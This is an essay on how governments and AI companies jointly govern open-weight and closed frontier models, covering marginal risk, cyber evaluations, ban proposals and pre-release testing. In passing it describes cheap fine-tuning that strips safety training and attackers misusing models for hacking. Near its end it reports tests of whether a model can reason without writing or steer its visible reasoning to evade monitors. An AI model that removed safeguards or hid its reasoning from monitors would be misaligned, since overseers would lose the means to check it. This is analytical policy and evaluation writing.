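# Public–private cooperation in governing open and closed frontier AI

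## Open and closed frontier models and who can control them

In public–private cooperation on governing frontier AI, governments and AI companies jointly manage the risks of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The best of them can write large programs and work through research problems. They can also find security flaws in other people's software, which helps attackers about as much as defenders. Governments also worry that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Who holds a model's weights strongly affects what anyone can do about such misuse.

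A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Producing them takes a great deal of expensive computing, but they can be copied as easily as any other very large file, and whoever has a copy can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service, either in an app or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the developer's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

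### Degrees of openness

Frontier models can be partly open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range from systems that only a company's own staff can use, through hosted access, to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. Between these extremes, a developer can let only approved researchers download a model. OECD's *AI openness* points out that a developer can also release parts of a model separately, such as the code that runs it without the weights, or the weights with hardly any documentation.

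"Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight", and people often misuse the term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, asks that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose (quoted in Foster, 2025, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*). It also asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found no such account in any of the sixteen notable open releases it examined. A Swiss public consortium did achieve full openness by publishing the weights, data and training code of a national model, which it trained on public supercomputers.

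Scientists need the missing training data to rebuild a model or check what went into it. The data matter much less for control, because people can misuse a model without rebuilding it. This is presumably why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts the release of weights alone as an open release.

Licences add little to developers' control over open models. Many developers publish weights under terms that forbid certain uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that developers can enforce them. They cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue a violator it can identify and reach, but does not disable the violator's copy of the model.

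In late 2026, American companies make the leading closed models and Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index to compare models over time. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on that index with a score of 368. Anthropic's main closed rivals are OpenAI and Google. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, a level that closed models had reached about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names the Chinese models GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the other capable open-weight models. The same company can release both kinds of model. OpenAI keeps its best models closed,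 but in August 2025 it published the weights of a smaller one, gpt-oss-120b.

### One model, first closed and then open

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a convenient example because it was, in practice, a closed model for twelve days before Moonshot released its weights. The company made the model available through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised on the Kimi website to release the full weights by 4 November. It released them on that date on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) described them as available for independent deployment.

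If someone had used the model during those twelve days to look for a way into a hospital's network, every request would have run on machines under Moonshot's control, and Moonshot could have noticed the pattern, closed the account and kept the records. If the same person had waited until 5 November, downloaded the weights and run them on rented machines, Moonshot would never have known. The table sets out the control points in each case. The later ones largely follow *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which stresses that a developer loses each of them for every downloaded copy.

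| Control point | K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own service | A downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | | |
| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Works | Works, and carries over into every copy |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Works, though some prompts get round it | Carries over until someone trains it away |
| Test the model, alone or with outsiders | Moonshot can repeat the tests after launch and act on them | Results can delay publication; later results can only support warnings |
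| Choose who gets access first | Moonshot can widen or narrow access at any time | The choice ends on publication |
| **After release** | | |
| Filter requests and answers | Moonshot runs the filters | The user can switch them off |
| Monitor use and investigate abuse | Moonshot has the records | Moonshot sees nothing; a hosting company might |
| Limit or refuse users | Moonshot can | Moonshot cannot; a hosting company can |
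| Patch a fault | One change reaches every user | Moonshot can offer a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | The service stops | Platforms can delete their copies; the others remain |

OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that developers of open-weight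 models cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update.

Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so it remains when the weights are published, but it can be removed cheaply. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can add a skill or weaken a safeguard. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. That model is old, and developers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove. But Casper and colleagues judge that the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. They add that even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tests of the original model therefore provide rather little information about the versions that other people make from it.

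Moonshot did use the remaining control, the training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks before the open release so that the model would not extend what freely available models could already do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot could reasonably answer that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro stayed within the limit the company had set. But Moonshot chose that limit, ran the test and published the result itself, so readers have to rely on its word.

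Keeping a model closed does not make it safe. Users also get past closed models' safeguards with prompts, and Toh and Jain note that researchers have stripped the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. The difference from open models is that a developer who hosts the model can detect such an attack and cut off the attacker.

Publication also leaves some controls in place, at least for the largest models. K3.1 Pro builds on a model with nearly three trillion parameters, too large for any ordinary computer to run. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from open weights at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Most other people who want K3.1 Pro will rent it from a company that hosts it, and that company can check identities, watch for abuse and refuse customers much as Moonshot can. People can avoid these checks by running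 smaller models on their own hardware. On Mozilla's index, the best model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top, and the best that fits on one server scored only ten points below. Hosts also differ in how willing they are to check for abuse, and a customer refused by one can try another.

Users of an open model gain the control that its developer gives up. Amazon (2026) said it released Ergo because customers wanted to control their AI, running it on their own hardware or adapting it with their own data. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company has good reason to want a model that nobody else can monitor, change or switch off.

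### What each side brings

Companies have the models, the engineers who understand them and, for closed models, records of how millions of people use them. No government has anything comparable. A ministry that wanted to know whether criminals were using a chatbot to write malware would have to ask the company that runs it.

A government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, and can fine or prosecute people who misuse a model. A company can promise to hold back a dangerous model, but it cannot make its competitors do so, and it may well lose customers to them if it acts alone. Governments also have secret knowledge that can help with safety testing. When a company tests whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent, its staff are partly guessing which advice a real attacker lacks, and a defence laboratory may know. As large buyers of software, governments can require safety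 features in the products they purchase. They can also fund work that the market neglects. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety.

Other parties matter more than they do in most industries. University researchers and nonprofit groups are independent, so their findings are more believable than a developer's. They usually have to study closed models on the developer's terms, but they can examine an open-weight model's weights without permission and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Hosting companies and repositories reach many users. Hugging Face alone carried more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and when it removes a model, it takes away the easiest way to get it. However, Casper and colleagues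 report that platforms of this size struggle to find the models that break their rules. Some hosts are also developers; Google, Microsoft and Amazon each develop models and host them for others.

Publishing a model changes what its developer and a government can offer each other. While K3.1 Pro ran only on Moonshot's machines, Moonshot could have told a government how people were misusing it, and the government could have named groups to watch for. After 4 November, Moonshot knew only about the customers who stayed with its own service. Hosts in several countries knew about some of the other use, and nobody knew about the rest.

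### From self-regulation to prohibition

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that governance sometimes bans conduct but very often does not. Governance arrangements can be ranked by how much of the decision the state makes, and Moonshot's release shows what each would mean in practice.

- **Self-regulation.** The company sets its own rules and answers to its customers and its reputation. Moonshot's removal of hacking material, which it then measured itself, is an instance.
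- **Voluntary agreement.** The company promises a government something definite, such as access to K3.1 Pro for testing before 4 November. The government can warn or persuade, but it cannot forbid publication. The US review scheme of August 2026 works on this basis, and so does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that six companies signed on 29 September 2026.
- **Co-regulation.** The law imposes a duty, for instance to assess and reduce serious risks, and companies help to write the rules that say how. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, belongs here.
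- **Licensing.** Moonshot may not publish until a regulator has given permission.
- **Prohibition.** The law forbids the publication of weights above some level of capability. Moonshot could still sell access to K3.1 Pro through its service.

Cooperation falls in the middle of this scale, mainly as voluntary agreements and co-regulation. Licensing also involves cooperation when the regulator relies on the company's tests and engineers to make its decision, as in practice it would have to. Even a ban requires someone to measure which models exceed its limit.

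*Beyond Training* (2026) offers some evidence on why industry self-regulation is not enough. It rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use under four political scenarios, and finds industry self-regulation the weakest of the four. The large providers already operate many of the mechanisms, including identity checks, output filters, rate limits and an off-switch, and could agree on a common minimum. But three other mechanisms fail outright because they need a trusted third party to verify what companies report, which self-regulation does not provide.

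Giving the state more control also has drawbacks. Toh and Jain describe classification by developers as fast but unverified, and classification by statutory thresholds as authoritative but slow and coarse. They would have independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, classify models instead, and would keep the weights of the most capable models off public download. Tse and colleagues, in a joint framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, prefer to widen access in stages and suspend a release only if the model crosses a defined red line. Both proposals apply light rules to weak models and strict ones near the frontier, but they differ on whether a frontier model's weights should ever be released.

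The same arrangement is also less effective for open weights than for a closed service. A regulator that licenses a service can attach conditions for as long as the service runs, and can suspend the licence if the company breaks them. For open weights, it makes a single decision before publication. Voluntary agreements have a similar gap. Even if Moonshot promised to report serious misuse of K3.1 Pro and did so for years, the promise would cover only its own customers unless other companies hosting the model also signed.

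## The case for cooperation instead of a ban on open release

A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would solve the problem of copies that nobody can monitor, if everyone obeyed it. Officials in Washington considered milder versions of this idea in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Fortune (2026) cited a report that the White House had considered requiring American companies that use Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese developers.

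People who oppose a ban and prefer joint management mostly rely on four premises:

1. Open weights bring competition, outside scrutiny, better defence and user control, and closed models cannot fully replace these.
2. The risks of open weights are real, but what matters is how much they add to what people can already do.
3. A ban is hard to enforce, and it pushes development to other countries.
4. Neither companies nor governments can manage the risks alone.

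Advocates of cooperation conclude that governments and companies should decide together which model weights are safe to publish, and under what conditions. Their argument is strong against a general ban by one country but much weaker against withholding a particular dangerous model.

### What open weights are good for

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a careful account of the benefits of open release, though some of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Anyone who has a model's weights can change the limits on what it may do, which the developer of a closed model sets for all users. Researchers who simulate online arguments, for example, need a model that will produce toxic speech, which most closed services suppress. Scientists can also repeat an experiment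 years later on the same weights, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Firms that build products on AI models get more suppliers to choose from.

The paper qualifies most of these benefits. Developers of open models do not see how people use their models, so they have less information for improving them. Open weights also do little to reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud companies. Renting the computing power to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and frontier models are now far larger. So open release mainly helps companies that build on existing models to compete, and does much less for those that want to train their own.

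An intrusion into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 provided a concrete example of this defensive benefit. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff first sent the attack logs to closed frontier models. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters rejected them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

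Closed providers could fix part of this by exempting defenders whose identity they have checked. They would find it harder to match the other advantage Hugging Face reported, that no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems.

### Measuring marginal risk

An open model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia already explains it. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools. They adapted a six-step method from computer security to assess it. One of their two worked examples applied the method to the automated search for security flaws in software, as of early 2024.

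1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states use software to find flaws automatically.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
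3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same search tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The authors knew of no case in which an attacker had successfully used one to automate the search. They also doubted that closed models were much safer for this purpose, because looking for flaws is often legitimate and a provider cannot easily tell when it is not.
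5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Language models were already extending the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what malware does.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the method does not always favour openness. When they applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because people had already used open image models to make many such images, and the models could run on a phone.

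Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, that their method does not weigh risks against benefits, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Cyberattack with the evidence of 2026

By 2026 the threat had changed, because models could carry out much of an attack as well as look for flaws. In July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with developers, reported how well the model could do this. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

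In one test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the strongest closed models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American closed models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would be harder to attack.

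K3 added no capability beyond what the best closed models already had. But the two agencies switched off the closed models' safeguards for this comparison, which criminals cannot do. Someone who wants to break into a company with Claude has to get around Anthropic's filters and may lose the account, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 was less skilled at attacks than the best closed models, but attackers faced fewer obstacles to using it. It was a moderate improvement on GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download.

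The gap between open and closed models has also narrowed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with the best closed models can use this lag to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress.

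There is less evidence from real attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uncovered a hacker who used DeepSeek to run a largely automated campaign in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the hacker's attempt to exploit one particular flaw with DeepSeek failed. The hacker used the company's own online service, so the campaign did not depend on the published weights, and DeepSeek could in principle have cut off the account. Criminals also misuse closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, from hacking to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases probably underrepresent misuse of downloaded models. Anthropic can see how people misuse Claude, and Unit 42 found its hacker through an exposed server, but a careful attacker who runs a downloaded model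 on private machines may leave no trace.

Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude only vague instructions and let it find the flaws, write the attack code and collect the data. It argues that the same person could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on local hardware. If that is right, open models have already caught up with closed ones for ordinary hacking and lag only on harder targets.

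Two of the assumptions from 2024 are also weaker now. Hugging Face found that defenders do not always have better access to the best tools. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in attack ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and K3.1 Pro's results on Moonshot's own test suggest that open models have since made a large jump as well. It is no longer safe to assume that a new open model adds little risk of cyberattack.

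The question remains unsettled for biological weapons. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. The models tested are now very old. UK AISI also warns against using its results on hacking to draw conclusions about other dangers.

### The case against open release

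Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, made an early and still strong case for keeping some models closed. They accepted that openness had served software well, but argued that AI is not comparable. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can usually write a fix, and most users want to install it. Faults in a model take longer to study and often have no clean fix. An attacker also has good reason to keep the faulty version, and can strip its safeguards and train it to do new harmful things. Seger and colleagues therefore expected openness to help attackers more than defenders as models improved.

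They concluded that developers should not publish some highly capable models, "at least not initially". Developers could give researchers and auditors special access in the meantime and publish later if defences improved. This is an argument for delaying some releases and refusing others, and opponents of a permanent ban on all open models have not answered it.

The strongest argument on this side is that nobody can undo a release. If a developer waits six months to publish a model that turns out to be harmless, users lose six months of benefits, but a dangerous model published at once remains a danger for as long as it is useful to anyone. Supporters of openness can reply that waiting achieves little if another company will publish an equally good model in the meantime. That is often correct, but it is the kind of reasoning that critics of marginal risk object to most.

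Their objection concerns the baseline. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, each release passes a marginal-risk test and becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total risk keeps growing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines AI developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already released. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, warns of a similar increase in risk when companies relax their safeguards because their rivals have done so. It adds that some harms grow with the number of users, so a company that copies a careless rival can increase the total harm even if each user faces no greater risk.

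*Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection more bluntly. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic would not become acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. The number of developers also matters. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though each can truthfully call its own share small.

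In a reply to the essay, a reader supposes that three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The risk of disaster is then (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. With two developers it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or about 86%, so the third adds only about three percentage points. The reader meant to correct the essay's arithmetic, but the calculation also shows how a small marginal risk can accompany an enormous total risk. The numbers are invented and concern building AI rather than publishing weights, but the same reasoning applies.

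A company that chooses its own baseline can nearly always find one that permits release. Moonshot set its limit for K3.1 Pro at what freely available models could already do, and the model stayed within it. But K3.1 Pro also scored almost 48 points higher on the hacking test than Moonshot's open model from July. Both comparisons are accurate. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI on similar grounds. OpenAI published gpt-oss after deciding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, a standard that changes with every release, and no outside body oversaw the decision.

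Marginal risk remains the right way to estimate what one release will change, but it does not show whether the total risk is acceptable. To judge that, someone has to fix the baseline, such as the models available on a certain date, and add up the changes since. A government could then limit how much the total may rise in a year. Individual companies are badly placed to do this because each controls only its own releases. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on release day is not enough to determine how much harm will follow, since later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous.

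### Monitor first or test first

In 2024 the US government chose to monitor open models without restricting them. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), covers the advantages and drawbacks of three policies for powerful general-purpose models: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions might keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, but they would slow safety research and might drive talent and investment abroad. Promoting openness would help small companies and universities but leave the government less able to understand the risks as they developed.

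NTIA recommended monitoring, in which the government would gather information from developers, hosting platforms and independent auditors, test both open and closed models, and build enough expertise to respond to any that posed an unacceptable risk. Responses could include limiting access to the weights. But NTIA noted that researchers had yet to develop many of the tests and methods this would require, and admitted that the policy would be expensive and might burden smaller companies.

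UK AISI and CAISI now do much of the technical work that NTIA had in mind, but their assessment of K3 gives scores without specifying a score at which either government would have objected. Monitoring also works better on a series of models than on a single model, because a finding that comes after a model is published can at best hold back the next one.

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, an essay for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a think tank, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that testing should come first. They propose a large public–private partnership to find out what the most malicious people could do with the most capable AI. They see no prospect of governments matching the companies' money and staff, while companies have little commercial reason to study how a hostile state might train a model to do harm.

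A public body would stand between the two sides. The proposal's preferred option was to build on the civilian AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had already set up, which are now UK AISI and CAISI. Its staff would work with companies on their most advanced models, protect their trade secrets and draw on classified knowledge where necessary. The body would need to be able to judge the quality of the companies' tests, without having to repeat them all. Its evaluators would report their findings but would not regulate the industry. Elected governments would decide whether a model's benefits justified its risks.

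In return for joining the partnership, companies could receive long government contracts that justify heavy investment, faster permits for data centres, help with protection against attack and easier immigration for scarce specialists. Governments could also publish guidance on safe development that would help a company show in court that it had taken reasonable care. Companies that received such support would have to accept public duties, and could not use it to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. The paper notes that an American law, the Defense Production Act, would let the president compel companies to take part, but it advises against relying on nationalisation or blunt coercion.

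One proposal for open weights is a presumption against releasing a frontier model's weights without an independent evaluation. The evaluators should test the model with its safeguards removed and after training it on the kind of data an attacker might use. These tests may still underestimate what people will eventually do with the model, because better techniques can make it considerably more capable after release.

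While the evidence is uncertain, NTIA's policy lets the developer publish, whereas the Hoover rule makes the developer wait. NTIA's approach is sensible for most models, because testing thousands of small models before release would cost far more than it was worth. The Hoover rule is easier to defend for the few models at the frontier, because evidence that arrives after a model is published comes too late for that model. Özcan and colleagues likewise want decisions about openness to rest on demonstrated safety.

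A weakness of the Hoover design is that a government that relies on companies for its defence also acquires an interest in their profits, as the authors observe. This could make it reluctant to stop a release that its partners want. The authors also admit that restrictions can slow the spread of dangerous abilities but cannot prevent it. If restrictions failed altogether, they argue, governments would need the partnership even more, because they would have to prepare defences against models that anyone could obtain.

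### The letter of July 2026

The industry responded to the talk of restrictions with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. According to Fortune (2026), 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, had signed when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on 24 July. PPC Land (2026) reports 77 organisations for the same date. A later version of the letter lists about 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, as well as companies such as Uber and DoorDash that mainly use AI rather than develop it.

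The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that developers lose control of them once they are released. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few providers, each becomes a single point of failure. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to pay for shared computing and other resources, but not to test models before release. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but a developer cannot withdraw published weights after they have caused harm.

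Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Fortune (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia. But commercial interest does not explain every signature. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic never signed, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business.

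On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever wanted a ban. In a statement published by Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. But he disagreed with the letter about defence, because he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs.

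On the same day, Nvidia launched an alliance of companies that develop open security tools and issued its own statement. *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* opposes blanket restrictions on open frontier models because they would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. It accepts that people can misuse open models, and calls for strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and rules against malicious use. It does not propose requiring government approval for releases.

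Both companies reject a blanket ban and want models evaluated, but they disagree on whether evaluation should be mandatory. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails its mandatory test. If the developer may not publish it, his proposal amounts to requiring a licence for frontier models, and for a developer with a dangerous model, it would have the same effect as a ban.

Anthropic has also made the marginal-risk argument on its own behalf. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on specific closed Anthropic models. The company replied that the order would achieve little because other models already offered the same capability.

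### What a ban would have to look like

A law against open release would first need to define which models it covers. Size is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. NTIA points out that people make sexual images of children with models below the minimum size then used to define a powerful general-purpose model, which was ten billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). A limit based on what models can do would make more sense, but someone would have to test each model before publication, with its safeguards removed, and would need the developer's help. A fixed limit would also gradually extend from a handful of companies to hundreds as cheaper training lets smaller developers match the abilities of today's best models.

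A ban would also have to apply to the right developers and users. If the United States prohibited only its own developers from publishing, it would not affect the best open models, which are Chinese. If it prohibited American companies from using Chinese weights, hospitals would comply but hackers would not. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly expects restrictions on access to favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

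Rules for repositories and hosting companies would probably do more, since most people who want a model as large as K3.1 Pro have to rent it from a host. But hosts abroad could keep offering it, and people can pass copies to one another. American courts might also strike down parts of such a law. Some who advised NTIA argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code, though legal scholars disagree about this.

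A temporary ban would be easier to justify than a permanent one. If every developer had to wait six months before publishing a frontier model's weights, defenders would have roughly ten to thirteen months to prepare instead of the current four to seven. That would be a considerable gain, but it depends on every developer waiting. If only American companies did, their open models would fall further behind the Chinese ones and defenders would gain almost nothing.

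Cooperation, like a ban, is limited by national borders. UK AISI and CAISI could test K3 before its weights came out because Moonshot offered it as an online service first, but neither agency had the authority to delay the weights' release. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing, too, would have to be global to work and would therefore need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks a limited agreement on AI and biological weapons may be possible, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China as well.

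## Government testing of closed models before release

A developer can give a closed model to a government weeks before anyone else gets it, and can still change or withhold it after seeing the test results. American developers do this voluntarily. CAISI in Washington and UK AISI in London run the best-documented tests. Since August 2026, the White House has also had a review scheme involving several other agencies.

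### The testing agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The government-technology outlet MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes both partnerships as ongoing, under updated memoranda of understanding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of companies to five.

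The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, outlines the terms of the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test a model before release, assess it again afterward and do research with the developer. Experts from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

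Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest flagship model, shows why this matters. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra got 63% right, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as the expert standard. But the model had refused to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Astra's real ability lies somewhere between 63% and 90%, so a tester with only the public version could not tell whether it had reached the 80% standard, but a tester with a version that never refuses could.

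The agreements let the company decide what to do about a bad result, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements as a result of CAISI's joint work with UK AISI on their systems.

### How Astra reached the public

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after its own staff, private contractors and two governments had examined it.

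The company's tests came first and mattered most for the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's safety policy. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

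OpenAI also brought in Irregular, a private security company, which gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI relied mainly on written tests for biological and chemical weapons. Astra scored 56% on one set of 322 questions about fixing virology experiments, compared with about 31% for a strong human expert, but it did worse than experts at correcting errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as able to give a novice meaningful help with known threats, but not to help an expert create a new one. The company focused on biology because it considers the possible harm greater than that from chemical weapons.

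UK AISI's published test of Astra addressed a different danger, that the model might act against its instructions without anyone noticing. Developers watch for this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. UK AISI ran four tests of how reliable this monitoring is.

- **Thinking without writing.** The institute gave Astra problems from mathematics competitions and did not let it write out any reasoning. It solved half of the problems at a difficulty that takes a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure was 3.6 minutes.
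- **Control over the written reasoning.** When told to follow some constraint in its reasoning, Astra did so on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. This control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.
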